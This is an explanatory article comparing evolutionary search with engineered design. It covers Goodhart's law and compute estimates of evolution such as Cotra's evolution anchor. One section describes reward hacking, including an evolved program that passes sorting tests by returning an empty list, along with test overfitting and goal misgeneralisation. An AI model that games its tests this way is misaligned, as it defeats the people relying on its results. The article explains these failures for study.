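# Evolutionary search and engineered design as routes to intelligence

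## Two ways to make an intelligent system

Evolutionary search and engineered design are two ways to make an intelligent system. Evolutionary search repeatedly makes variants of existing candidates, scores them and keeps the better ones. In engineered design, people choose the parts of a system based on an understanding of how those parts will work. Evolutionary search produced the human brain without anyone directing it, while people engineer bridges and payroll programs. Most modern artificial intelligence (AI) combines the two, because people design the learning method and the test while an automatic process finds the rest of the system.

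The comparison between evolutionary search and engineered design is about as old as the field of artificial intelligence. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the British mathematician Alan Turing asked how anyone might program a machine to pass for a person in a typed conversation. He first estimated how long the job would take by design alone. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day. At that rate, about sixty workers might produce the roughly one billion digits needed in fifty years if they threw nothing away, so he wanted a quicker method.

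Turing's alternative was to build a simple "child machine", teach it, see how well it learned, and then try another. He compared this process to evolution: the machine's structure corresponds to hereditary material, changes to it correspond to mutations, and the experimenter's judgment takes the place of natural selection. He expected it to be faster than evolution, because "the survival of the fittest is a slow method for measuring advantages" and an intelligent experimenter should be able to speed it up. The experimenter also doesn't have to wait for random mutations, since someone who can trace the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change that will fix it.

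Turing had already written of "genetical or evolutionary search" in a 1948 report published only after his death. This kind of search looks for a combination of genes, using survival value as the criterion. He set it beside intellectual and cultural searches, and held that intellectual activity consists mainly of various kinds of search. If he was right, a designer is also searching, but with much better information about where to look, and evolution and design differ in degree.

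### The evolutionary loop

Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, reduce evolution to replication, variation and selection. None of these requires DNA, so a computer can run the process on anything it can copy. One of their examples is a legged robot that has to learn to walk. With some invented numbers, the loop goes like this:

1. An engineer decides on a format in which a string of numbers describes a controller for the legs, and fills a starting population with 100 random strings.
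2. A simulator runs each controller and records how far the robot walks before it falls. That distance is the *fitness function*, the rule that scores each candidate and so decides which ones the search keeps. The simulated floor and gravity are the *test environment*. One scoring of one candidate is an *evaluation*.
3. The program deletes the 80 controllers with the lowest scores.
4. It copies the remaining 20 with small random changes, often splicing parts of two parents together, until there are 100 again.
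5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the scores stop rising or the budget runs out.

After 200 rounds, the search has run 20,000 evaluations. The programmers never specified what a knee is for. The changes are random, but each round starts from the best of the previous round, so small gains add up. Without step 3, the population would drift at random.

Natural evolution has no explicit fitness function. Organisms compete for limited resources, and the lineages that reproduce persist. Lehman and colleagues describe digital experiments that also lack an explicit fitness function, in which programs compete for processor time or storage space.

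### From blind selection to design from theory

Methods range from natural selection to a proof on paper, and they can be ordered by how much understanding goes into each change. Natural selection involves none, because the variation is random and no one has set a goal. Horse breeding, which people also use as an analogy for AI training, still depends on random variation, but the breeder picks the parents, so the selection reflects a human purpose.

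Gradient descent, the method used to train nearly all current neural networks, replaces random changes with calculated ones. At each step, it uses calculus to find which way to adjust every parameter in the network to reduce the error. This gives it far more information than the single score that evolutionary search gets for each candidate, since a large network has billions of parameters. However, the error has to vary smoothly with the parameters, and some measures, such as a count of passed tests, do not.

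Trial-and-error engineering is further along. A person proposes each change for a reason and then checks whether it worked, as Turing's experimenter does. Design from theory is at the far end, where the engineer calculates what will work and tests only to confirm the calculation.

Hannun (2021), in *The Role of Evolution in Machine Intelligence*, lays out a similar ordering for AI research. The lowest level is "emergent evolution", in which the researcher supplies little more than an artificial physics and waits for self-copying things to appear. Next come systems whose rules of mutation and scoring can themselves evolve, then ordinary evolutionary algorithms with fixed rules, then machine learning. In Hannun's account, leaving out assumptions requires more computation, much of it wasted on uninteresting behaviour, but any assumption a researcher builds in may be wrong and so limit what the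 system can become. Hannun wanted more research at the evolutionary end, partly because natural evolution ran about a billion times longer than the few years in which a child learns. That argument is weaker than it looks, as Hannun partly concedes, because a step of evolution and a step of learning may make very different amounts of progress.

Today's AI is built with methods from several points on the range. For a large language model, people choose the network's structure, the training data and the measure of error, largely by trial and error. Hannun observed that researchers typically don't know why one network structure is more accurate than another. Gradient descent then sets the parameters, and reinforcement learning adjusts them further by making the actions that earned a higher score more likely. Evolutionary algorithms were little used for tuning networks when Hannun wrote, but they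 have since found a new use, in which language models write the variants. Most of the work therefore falls in the middle of the range, and very little of it is design from theory. Turing foresaw one consequence, that the teacher of a learning machine would often be largely ignorant of what was going on inside it.

### What a search costs

A simple identity covers the bill for any search:

total cost = candidates tried × cost of scoring one + cost of building the test

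If the walking robot's simulator needs 30 seconds per evaluation, 20,000 evaluations take 600,000 seconds, or about a week on one computer. If each evaluation instead takes two minutes on a real robot, with a person there to stand it up after each fall, the same search takes about 670 hours of that person's time. The simulator therefore saves labor if it takes less than 670 hours to write, but it may take longer.

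The first term depends heavily on how much each trial reveals. A lock with ten dials, each numbered 0 to 9, has 10<sup>10</sup> settings. If the lock gives no sign until all ten dials are right, the only option is to try the settings one by one, which takes about 5 billion tries on average. If each dial clicks when it reaches its correct digit, ten tries per dial are enough, so the lock takes at most 100 tries to open. An evolutionary search could also open this second lock by counting the correct dials as its score, changing one dial at random each time, and undoing any change that lowers the score. Starting with every dial wrong, it would need about 260 tries on average.

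| Method | Tries needed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Blind trial, no feedback | up to 10,000,000,000 | about 1,600 years |
| Random changes, scored by number of correct dials | about 260 on average | about 22 minutes |
| One dial at a time, listening for the click | up to 100 | about 8 minutes |
| Knowledge of the mechanism | a handful | under a minute |

On the silent lock, the evolutionary loop does no better than guessing, because every wrong setting scores the same and selection has no basis for keeping one over another. Whether a search is hopeless or easy depends mostly on whether partly correct solutions score higher than entirely wrong ones.

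Turing made a related point about teaching. If a teacher can communicate only through rewards and punishments, the information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number given. A child who had to discover the text of a poem by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would be hit many times before learning it. Thirty-four yes-or-no answers could in principle identify one setting among ten billion, but only if each question ruled out half the remaining settings, and choosing such questions takes some understanding of the lock.

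The last row of the table favors the locksmith because it omits the years spent learning how locks work. A fair comparison would count that time as part of design, spread over all the locks the knowledge will open, whereas a combination found by search opens only one. The two routes are hard to compare in practice for the same reason, since people log evaluations but rarely record the time and effort behind an engineer's understanding.

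### Why a score is only a proxy

The identity does not show whether the winner is any good. A search selects only on the score, which is a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what the designer wants. For example, distance travelled before falling is a proxy for walking well. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) says that in machine learning generally, the training objective is also at best a proxy for the true goal.

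Goodhart's law describes what tends to happen next. Its familiar version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975, about monetary policy, that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. Keith Hoskin reworded the idea, and the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern popularised it. *‘Improving ratings’* (Strathern, 1997) is about the audit of British universities.

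*Embedded Agency* (2019) separates several mechanisms behind the law, two of which matter most for search. The *regressional* form is mild. A basketball team drafted on height alone will stand out less for skill than for height, because the two correlate only loosely, but it will still be better than a random team. In the *extremal* form, strong selection pushes candidates out of the range in which the correlation held. A scout who searched the world for the very tallest people would start to find people with medical conditions that make running difficult. The extremal form is harder to anticipate because it can appear suddenly as the search gets stronger.

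The law does not always bite, and recent mathematics gives some idea of when it does. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, write the score as

M = G + ξ

where G is what the designer wants and ξ is the discrepancy between the two. Optimising means keeping only candidates whose M exceeds some bar m, and then raising the bar. That is close to what step 3 of the evolutionary loop does.

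Suppose first that G and ξ both follow bell curves, so extreme values of either are very rare. The survivors' G then keeps rising as the designer raises the score needed to survive. If G and ξ are independent, with variances 4 and 1, G makes up about four fifths of a very high score. The correlation between score and G among the survivors still shrinks towards zero, so the score gets worse at telling good candidates apart, but the designer does get candidates with high G. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this case benign.

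When the discrepancy has a *heavy tail*, meaning that enormous values of ξ are much more common than enormous values of G, a very high score most likely reflects a very large discrepancy. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which further optimisation is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct an example of the strong form where large discrepancies coincide with low values of G. With one choice of their tail parameter, doubling the score threshold cuts the expected value of G to a quarter.

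They chose those distributions, and the theorem does not establish which tail a particular test has. They call for empirical work on that question. In a simulator, a heavy tail might come from bugs. A better gait might double the distance a robot walks, while a bug in the simulated physics might multiply it by a thousand.

The strength of the search also matters. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves, within a formal model, that an imperfect proxy can improve on present performance when the optimiser's capabilities are limited enough, but that a sufficiently capable optimiser produces catastrophe unless the proxy specifies the true goal in astronomical detail. A test's past success is therefore weak evidence that it will work with a stronger search.

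### Reward hacking, overfitting and goal misgeneralisation

A candidate can score well and still disappoint, and the cure depends on how it does so.

*Reward hacking*, or specification gaming, means raising the score in a way the designer did not intend. Lehman and colleagues report a case from GenProg, a system that repairs faulty programs by evolving them. Researchers gave it a broken sorting program and tests that checked whether the output was in order. GenProg's solution always returned an empty list, which passed because the tests did not count it as out of order.

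*Overfitting to the test* means exploiting an accidental feature of the test that will not recur outside it. In another experiment that Lehman and colleagues recount, simulated creatures had to learn during their lives which objects were food and which were poison. Networks with almost no connections did very well because the researchers had presented food and poison in strict alternation, so a network could ignore the object in front of it and simply reverse its last result. Randomising the order solved the problem. For language models, the extreme case is a benchmark whose questions have leaked into the training data. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) describes such a benchmark as measuring interpolation within known data.

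*Goal misgeneralisation* occurs when a system does well in training but competently pursues something else when conditions change. For example, a mail robot might be trained in a building where the post room is always at the end of the corridor. If the post room is then moved, the robot still opens doors and steers around people flawlessly, but it delivers the mail to the end of the corridor.

The boundaries between these failures are not sharp. Lehman and colleagues classify the alternating food as a badly specified fitness function, along with the empty list. But a *held-out test*, one that played no part in the search, separates the two cases well. New lists scored by the same rule would not have exposed the empty list, because the rule was wrong, whereas a new order of food and poison immediately exposed the networks that relied on the alternation. The mail robot would pass any number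 of new tests in buildings with the post room in the usual place, and when it finally failed, it would still move skillfully but go to the wrong door.

Two questions therefore apply to every case from the human brain to the language models of 2026, as far as the evidence allows. How many evaluations did the search need, and how much work did it take to build the test, compared with deliberate design? And did the search produce what somebody wanted, or only what the test measured?

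## The human brain: how much computation evolution used

Evolution produced at least one general intelligence, so the history of the brain gives some idea of how much computation such a search can take. The obvious measure is the number of organisms that natural selection has tested. In 2004, the computer scientist Eric Baum estimated very roughly that between 10<sup>30</sup> and 10<sup>40</sup> creatures have existed on Earth. That count treats a bacterium and an elephant as one evaluation each, and it includes a lot of evolution that an engineer could skip. For example, an engineer evolving an intelligent program wouldn't need to evolve cell chemistry first, because computers run on electricity.

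In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) examined whether computers would soon be fast enough to repeat the search that led to human intelligence. They cited Baum's figure but counted only nervous systems, which are less than a billion years old. Scoring candidates usually takes most of the computation in an evolutionary algorithm, and to score a candidate brain, a computer plausibly has to let it develop, learn and act. They therefore counted neurons rather than animals and estimated the computation needed to simulate them all.

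### Shulman and Bostrom's estimate

The unit of cost is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a computer. FLOP/s is the number of such operations per second. The estimate has four steps:

1. About 10<sup>19</sup> insects are alive at any time. Give each of them the 10<sup>5</sup> neurons of a fruit fly, which is generous, because most of the smaller ones may have only a few thousand. That makes 10<sup>24</sup> neurons.
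2. Multiply by ten to cover birds, reptiles, mammals and the small aquatic crustaceans called copepods. That makes 10<sup>25</sup>. Humans hardly affect the total, since before agriculture they had fewer than 10<sup>18</sup> neurons between them.
3. Simulate a billion years of this within one year of running time. The computer has to run a billion times faster than life, so at every moment it does the work of 10<sup>25</sup> × 10<sup>9</sup> = 10<sup>34</sup> neurons.
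4. Multiply by the FLOP/s needed to simulate one neuron at its natural speed.

The fourth number is the most uncertain, because it depends on how much of a neuron's behaviour a simulation must reproduce. The table shows the product for each of Shulman and Bostrom's figures for the computation needed per neuron.

| Model of a neuron | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for the whole run |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract model of groups of neurons | 1 to 10 | 10<sup>34</sup> to 10<sup>35</sup> |
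| Very simple single neuron | 1,000 | 10<sup>37</sup> |
| Hodgkin-Huxley model, with realistic electrical behaviour | 1,200,000 | 10<sup>40</sup> |
| Detailed model with many compartments | 10<sup>9</sup> to 10<sup>10</sup> | 10<sup>43</sup> to 10<sup>44</sup> |

Shulman and Bostrom give the range as 10<sup>31</sup> to 10<sup>44</sup> FLOP/s. The upper end matches their inputs, but the lower end is a thousand times too low. A lower end of 10<sup>31</sup> would require simulating each neuron with only one operation every thousand seconds. They may have subtracted the three orders of magnitude for abstract models twice, which would give exactly 10<sup>31</sup>, but this is a guess.

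Correcting the slip makes one of Shulman and Bostrom's conclusions safer. They wrote that a century of Moore's law, the long trend towards cheaper and faster chips, would not close the gap. The fastest supercomputer at the time, Japan's K computer, ran at 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP/s, and ordinary computers had recently taken about 6.7 years to become ten times more powerful. At that pace, a century adds 15 orders of magnitude, for a total of almost exactly 10<sup>31</sup> FLOP/s. With the printed figure, their conclusion is barely true, and would be false if the starting machine were slightly more powerful. The corrected figure leaves even the least demanding simulation three orders of magnitude away after a century.

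### Cotra's evolution anchor

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, made a second estimate in 2020. She was forecasting when people could afford to train a "transformative" AI model, one that would change the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. Her *evolution anchor* is the total computation that nervous systems have done since they first arose.

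Cotra started from the age of the first neurons, about 600 million years, which she rounded to 10<sup>16</sup> seconds. She then assumed that the average ancestor over that time was tiny and did about as much computation as a nematode, a small worm. She gave each worm 10,000 FLOP/s and assumed 10<sup>21</sup> ancestors alive at once:

10<sup>21</sup> animals × 10<sup>4</sup> FLOP/s × 10<sup>16</sup> seconds = 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP

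Including large brains would not change the result much, even though the estimate treats worms as the typical animal. Cotra put each human brain at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s, so today's roughly seven billion people contribute about 7 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP/s, slightly less than the 10<sup>25</sup> she assigned to the worms. Humans also add nothing to the total for most of evolutionary history, because they did not yet exist.

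Cotra's figure is a total, whereas Shulman and Bostrom's is a speed that a computer must sustain for a year. A year has about 3 × 10<sup>7</sup> seconds, so their corrected range totals 3 × 10<sup>41</sup> to 3 × 10<sup>51</sup> FLOP. Her 10<sup>41</sup> falls just below that range.

That agreement is partly luck, because two differences between the estimates cancel. Cotra allowed about 33 FLOP/s per neuron, based on the 302 neurons of the nematode *C. elegans*, while Shulman and Bostrom's low estimate assumes one. But she also counted about thirty times fewer neurons. Combining Shulman and Bostrom's neuron count and billion years with Cotra's FLOP/s per neuron gives about 10<sup>43</sup> FLOP. Neurons don't do floating-point arithmetic, so all these figures measure the computation needed to imitate a nervous system at some chosen level of detail, and that choice alone changes the result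 by ten orders of magnitude.

Even the lowest of these totals far exceeds the computation used in any AI training run. In a 2022 summary of Cotra's report, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, compared her figure with the 2.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP that Google used to train its language model PaLM. As of September 2025, the largest published estimate for a training run was about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, for xAI's Grok 4. Developers have probably exceeded that since, but 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP is 200 trillion times the Grok 4 estimate.

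### The cost of simulating a world

Both estimates cover only the neurons. In *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, Sempere objected that neurons respond to stimuli, so a simulation of evolution must also compute the world that supplies those stimuli. For instance, a computer training a program to play Go has to keep track of the board as well as run the program. Sempere did not know how rich a world would have to be to produce intelligence. His examples ranged from the video game Minecraft, which he put at about 5 × 10<sup>11</sup> FLOP/s, to a 6 × 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP/s supercomputer used only to predict the atmosphere.

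Running one Minecraft world for 10<sup>16</sup> seconds would add 5 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, which is negligible beside 10<sup>41</sup>, but one such world could not hold 10<sup>21</sup> worms. Suppose the simulation used 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP/s for neurons and another 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> for the environment, which is too little to change the rounded total. The Earth's surface measures about 5 × 10<sup>14</sup> square metres, so each plot of ten metres by ten would get nearly 10<sup>12</sup> FLOP/s, roughly what a good graphics card provides. That would be enough for a fairly detailed landscape. But it amounts to only 4,000 FLOP/s per worm, too little to simulate much of each worm's surroundings. If every worm needed 10<sup>11</sup> FLOP/s of surroundings, the total would rise to 10<sup>48</sup> FLOP.

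Cotra thought it likely that running the model would take more computation than running its environment. For a model that works with text or images, the environment needs almost no computation. For programs that play video games, she understood the game and the player to need similar amounts. Shulman and Bostrom also left the environment out of their figure, and they doubted that a close copy of nature would be the best place to evolve intelligence. A designer could build an artificial environment that rewards abstract reasoning and test each candidate in far fewer operations than its brain would perform in a lifetime. They granted that simulating an environment accurately down to microscopic physics would take an utterly infeasible amount of computation. Using robots in the real world would avoid the simulation, but repeating the important steps might then take millions of years.

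These replies are good reasons to think that an engineer could do better than evolution, but they are weaker as a defence of 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP as a ceiling. The ceiling rests on this much computation having already worked once, in a world with soil, weather, parasites and other evolving animals. An engineer who replaces all of that with puzzles may well succeed, but the history of life no longer guarantees that 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP would be enough.

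Ahuja and Schmidt set out to extend Sempere's criticism but found it hard to make progress, so *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* collects the published objections instead. The highest figure in its table is 10<sup>60</sup> FLOP, from a blogger called meanderingmoose, for simulating the whole Earth at the level of molecules. The forecaster Ege Erdil derived 10<sup>45</sup> FLOP from the energy available on Earth and the minimum energy a computation physically requires. Jennifer Lin raised a different problem, which has no number in the table. Anyone searching for a brain-like design must first specify a space of possible designs that contains one, and nobody knows how to do that. Evolution already had such a space in DNA and the chemistry of development.

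Ahuja and Schmidt then adjusted Erdil's method because living things compute much less efficiently than physics permits. They converted energy into FLOP at the rate of the human brain, which gave 6 × 10<sup>40</sup>, and of the whole human body, which gave 2 × 10<sup>40</sup>. They present both results as upper bounds, and both are below Cotra's estimate. In their summary, they describe the starting point as the total energy that the Earth receives from the Sun, but the results are too small for that. A brain that performs 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s on 20 watts could have done about 10<sup>47</sup> FLOP with 600 million years of sunlight. The calculation presumably counts only a small share of the energy, and the bound is then no more reliable than the estimate of that share. Also, a limit on the computing that animals did doesn't limit the computation needed to simulate their surroundings. Wind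 does no computing, for example, but a computer may need a vast number of operations to simulate it.

### Why natural selection is a wasteful search

An engineer would not have to repeat everything evolution did, because much of it had little to do with intelligence. Natural selection favours whatever leaves more descendants. As Shulman and Bostrom point out, a cleverer animal may need more food or take longer to mature, and these disadvantages can outweigh the benefit. Where most animals die young, they have little time to benefit from an ability to learn. Much of selection also goes into contests like the one between parasites and immune systems, in which both sides keep changing and neither gains a lasting lead.

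Evolution also repeats failed mutations because nothing in the process records the results. A mutation that has killed every embryo carrying it will still turn up in later generations. A person who noticed that several mutations had similar effects could test one and predict the others, but natural selection tests each separately. Populations can also settle on a design that no small change improves, even when a much better one exists. An engineer could get past such a point by changing the test or arranging a series of gradually harder tests.

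Good mutations spread slowly. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*, gives two standard formulas from population genetics. If carriers of a gene have on average 1 + *s* times as many children as everyone else, in a population of *N*, then

probability that the gene spreads to everyone = 2*s*

generations it takes to do so = 2 ln(*N*) / *s*

A 3% fitness advantage is large for a single mutation, but a mutation with that advantage has only a 6% chance of spreading. Most such mutations disappear by chance while they are rare. In a population of 100,000, those that spread take an average of 768 generations to reach everyone.

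A particular mutation also has to occur before it can spread. Suppose the population is a million and copying errors change each letter of DNA about once in 10<sup>8</sup> copies. A given error then appears about once every hundred generations. Since each occurrence has a 6% chance of spreading, it takes around 1,700 generations on average for a successful one to appear, and another 920 for it to spread. At 25 years per generation, one 3% improvement takes about 65,000 years.

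Parts that depend on each other are even harder to evolve. Yudkowsky supposes a gene B that gives a 5% advantage, but only to animals that also carry gene A. While only 1% of the population has A, the average advantage of B is 0.05%, and its chance of spreading is one in a thousand. In practice, A must become common through its own advantage before B can spread, and a third gene that depends on both can spread only after they have. Selection cannot preserve a useless gene for later use.

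A human designer does this all the time. Yudkowsky's example is a programmer who writes a mechanism with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon. He lists several abilities that make it possible:

- People design a part in anticipation of other parts that don't exist yet.
- They change several connected parts at once.
- They can learn from a single test.
- They locate the source of a problem and reason about it in the abstract.
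- They choose which changes are worth trying.

People also copy each other's solutions. A programmer can post one online for strangers to use, but foxes can't inherit a new venom that evolves in snakes.

Yudkowsky admits that he can't fully explain how people manage any of this, and that no human technology matches a butterfly's ability to reproduce itself. One reader replied that random changes can still be worth trying if each test takes little enough time or effort. That is a fair point about computers, which can run in an hour what takes a population of animals many thousands of years. But it only makes each trial easier to run and doesn't reduce the number of trials.

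### How much a generation can learn

The speed calculation followed one mutation at a time, but many can spread through a population at once. The total that selection can achieve depends on how much information it adds to the gene pool each generation. In *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, another 2007 essay, Yudkowsky put the limit for mammals at one bit per generation, or the answer to one yes-or-no question. Intuitively, if half the offspring die, selection has made one choice between two halves.

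In a chapter of *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms* (2003), the physicist David MacKay gave a very different answer for species that reproduce sexually. In his model, a genome is a string of *G* bits, each either good or bad, and an organism's fitness is its number of good bits. Each generation produces twice as many children as the population can hold, and the fitter half survive. The population gains at most about one bit per generation if mutation is the only source of variety, but it can gain on the order of √*G* bits if children inherit a random mixture of their parents' bits.

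The square root comes from the spread of scores among the children. If each bit is good or bad at random, the number of good bits varies from child to child with a standard deviation of about √*G*/2. Keeping the better half raises the average by about 0.8 standard deviations, or 0.4√*G* good bits. With a hundred million bits, that is 4,000 in one generation. The survivors then mix their genes again, which restores most of the spread, so selection can produce a similar gain in the next generation. Without mixing, good mutations that arise in different families can never be combined in one descendant, and the descendants of the best individual soon take over. Further variety then has to come from new mutations, most of which are harmful.

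Recombination also lets a population tolerate more copying errors. In the same model, if each bit has a probability *m* of flipping when it is copied, selection can maintain a genome of about 1/*m* bits without recombination and about 1/*m*<sup>2</sup> bits with it.

MacKay's result depends on fitness being strictly additive, so that a good bit adds the same amount of fitness whatever the other bits are. Gene B above violates this assumption because it adds nothing without A. A 1995 derivation that allowed for sexual reproduction put the limit at a small fraction of a bit per generation. Its author later argued that additivity is too unrealistic for MacKay's result to apply to any real organism. Real genes are partly dependent on each other, so the true rate probably lies between the two results.

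The rate at which selection can add information matters a great deal for the human brain. Humans and chimpanzees last shared an ancestor about six million years ago, or 240,000 generations at 25 years each. At one bit per generation, selection could have added at most 30 kilobytes of information since then, less than a small digital photo. At 10,000 bits per generation, the limit would hardly constrain human evolution. Either way, each life contributes little information. In a population of a million, even the higher rate comes to one hundredth of a bit per animal.

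### What engineers might save

Shulman and Bostrom thought an engineer could plausibly avoid enough of this waste to cut their estimate by many orders of magnitude. They found no basis for saying how many, and wrote that it could be 5, 10 or 25 for all anyone knew. The next table applies these reductions to the corrected totals.

| Saving | Cheapest neuron model | Most detailed neuron model | Compared with 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP (Grok 4) |
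|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 × 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP | 3 × 10<sup>51</sup> FLOP | at least 600 trillion times larger |
| 5 orders of magnitude | 3 × 10<sup>36</sup> | 3 × 10<sup>46</sup> | at least 6 billion times larger |
| 10 orders | 3 × 10<sup>31</sup> | 3 × 10<sup>41</sup> | at least 60,000 times larger |
| 25 orders | 3 × 10<sup>16</sup> | 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> | smaller in both cases |

Reducing the computation evolution used by 5 orders of magnitude would still leave artificial evolution of a brain out of reach for the foreseeable future, while a reduction of 25 would mean developers already have enough computing power, whichever neuron model is right. The bottom-left figure is absurd, since the K computer could have done that much work in three seconds, and it shows how little the adjusted estimate rules out. The original range covered 10 orders of magnitude, and uncertainty about the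 reduction widens it to 35 if there may be no reduction at all.

The amount of computation saved also depends on the method. Keeping the evolutionary loop but with a cleaner fitness test saves some, and switching to gradient descent may save much more. Shulman and Bostrom therefore concluded that the argument for evolving AI by brute force depends crucially on gains from clever search that they could not estimate. They also had to assume that the evolution of intelligence on Earth was not a fluke, because otherwise a single rerun would probably fail.

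### The evolution anchor in forecasts

Cotra did not expect anyone to rerun evolution. She used the anchor as the top of a range of guesses about how much computation it would take to train a transformative model with the methods of 2020. Epoch AI gives the median and weight for each of her six anchors:

| Anchor | Assumption about training | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | as much computation as a brain does from birth to age 32 | 10<sup>28</sup> | 5% |
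| Neural network, short horizon | a network about as powerful as a brain, with feedback within minutes | 10<sup>32</sup> | 15% |
| Genome | a brain's processing power, with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10<sup>33</sup> | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | the same network, with feedback after hours or days | 3 × 10<sup>34</sup> | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | the same network, with feedback after weeks or years | 10<sup>37</sup> | 20% |
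| Evolution | as much computation as all nervous systems in history | 10<sup>41</sup> | 10% |

She kept the remaining 10% for the possibility that every anchor was far too low, so even she treated the evolution anchor as only a rough upper bound. Some readers gave it more weight. Sempere had found it especially persuasive because he accepted that anyone who used as much computation as evolution would have a high chance of producing something as intelligent as a human. A reader who distrusts every comparison between brains and neural networks may find no other anchor persuasive, and that reader has the most reason to worry about how much computation it would take to simulate the environment.

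Cotra combined the anchors with forecasts of spending, chip prices and algorithmic progress, and got a median date of 2050. Marius Hobbhahn, another AI researcher, thought evolutionary algorithms were so inefficient that the evolution anchor should get a weight of only 3%.

Yudkowsky rejected the whole approach in a 2021 essay, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*. He thought the amount of computation a biological process used was a poor guide to how much an engineered system would need, because the two reach intelligence by different routes. He also expected researchers to find a new method whose effect could not be modeled as a steady rate of algorithmic progress. If existing methods would take until the 2050s, people would look for better ones and probably find them before then. He therefore expected an earlier date, but his argument gave no way to calculate it.

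*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), a retrospective on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares Cotra's forecast with what followed. Her inputs implied that effective compute, the amount of computation multiplied by how efficiently algorithms use it, would grow about 3.6-fold a year. It grew about 10.7-fold a year, which over five years compounds to a 140,000-fold increase rather than a 600-fold one. Her estimates of spending and chip prices were fairly close. Her main error was assuming algorithmic gains of about 30% a year, when the actual figure was about 200%.

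Cotra had based that number mostly on one study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 program halved every 16 months. She then assumed slower progress for a transformative model, because researchers could not work directly towards a target nobody had reached yet. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where people have already made the simple gains. Cotra had written that she spent less time on this part of her forecast than on any other.

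The retrospective finds Yudkowsky's objection partly right. The new method he expected has not appeared, and progress has come mostly from more computation and steady improvements, as Cotra assumed. But he was right to expect an earlier date than hers. When the analyst John Crox put updated growth rates into a later version of Cotra's model, it gave 2030 for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do nearly all the mental work people can. The retrospective counts this as a success because it matches current expectations. This is weaker support than it sounds, because AGI has not arrived and the model's date is being compared with other forecasts.

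The evolution anchor had little influence on the model's dates, which barely change if every anchor except a mid-range brain-based one is removed. The retrospective mistakenly gives the evolution anchor as 10<sup>45</sup> FLOP, ten thousand times Cotra's figure of 10<sup>41</sup>, but this doesn't affect the argument. Reaching 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP from Grok 4's training run would take about 26 years if computation alone kept growing at its recent rate of 3.6-fold a year. Part of that growth comes from rising budgets, and Cotra capped spending on a training run at 1% of the largest country's annual output.

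## The human brain: whether one success shows that intelligence is easy to build

People who argue that AI is feasible often assume that a second run of evolution would produce intelligence again. The estimates of evolution's computation depend on the same assumption. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1976 that the existence of several intelligent animals should give engineers great confidence of matching them "in short order". He compared AI researchers to inventors before the aeroplane, who could see from birds, bats and insects that heavy things can fly.

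Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, reduces the argument to two premises:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence, mechanically and without miracles.
2. If evolution could do that, people can probably produce human-level AI before long, which he takes to mean within centuries.

Chalmers believed premise 2 because evolution had no intelligence or foresight, and people have both. The phrase "without miracles" in premise 1 also rules out extraordinary luck, so anyone who thinks evolution needed such luck has to reject that premise. Chalmers found it plausible but did not examine how much luck was involved.

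Chalmers used the argument only as a first step towards the claim that machines will one day far surpass people. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2022) disputes that larger claim because he doubts that machine intelligence could keep growing fast enough. But he grants, for the sake of argument, that machines may approach human intelligence.

### Two versions of the argument

Shulman and Bostrom distinguish two versions of the argument. Both depend on the premise that human intelligence was "non-hard" for evolution, so that most planets with life would also produce it.

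In the *argument from evolutionary algorithms*, engineers rerun evolution on computers. This version also depends on computers soon becoming fast enough to match the selection that took place in nature, which they can't do unless engineers enormously reduce the computation required.

In the *argument from problem difficulty*, engineers may use any method. This version depends on a different premise, that a problem can't be extremely difficult for engineers if it wasn't hard for evolution. Something outside biology has to support that premise, such as the record of AI research. Shulman and Bostrom add that a reader with enough faith in AI researchers doesn't need the evolutionary argument, because that reader would expect them to solve even problems that evolution couldn't. The argument therefore matters most to people with moderate faith in engineers.

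There is some reason for that faith. In *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, Shulman lists fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission as things that are relatively hard for evolution but relatively easy for a modern civilisation. He also allows that the advantage of intelligent search may vary by problem.

*Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), a note from the computer files of the AI pioneer John McCarthy, doubted that existing ideas would be adequate even with a billion times the processing power of the day. That was a thousand times more than Moravec thought necessary. The note also suggested that the computers of 1976 could already reach human-level intelligence if somebody programmed them well enough. If so, engineers needed new ideas, and evolution's success gives little indication of how long those take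 to find.

### The comparison with flight

Flight supports Moravec's argument. It evolved separately in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats, as Skeptic's *The Asteroid That Made a Mouse Into a Man* recounts. Engineers then achieved it with very few trials. The Wright brothers tested between 100 and 200 small wing shapes in a wind tunnel and built three gliders before their powered aircraft flew in 1903.

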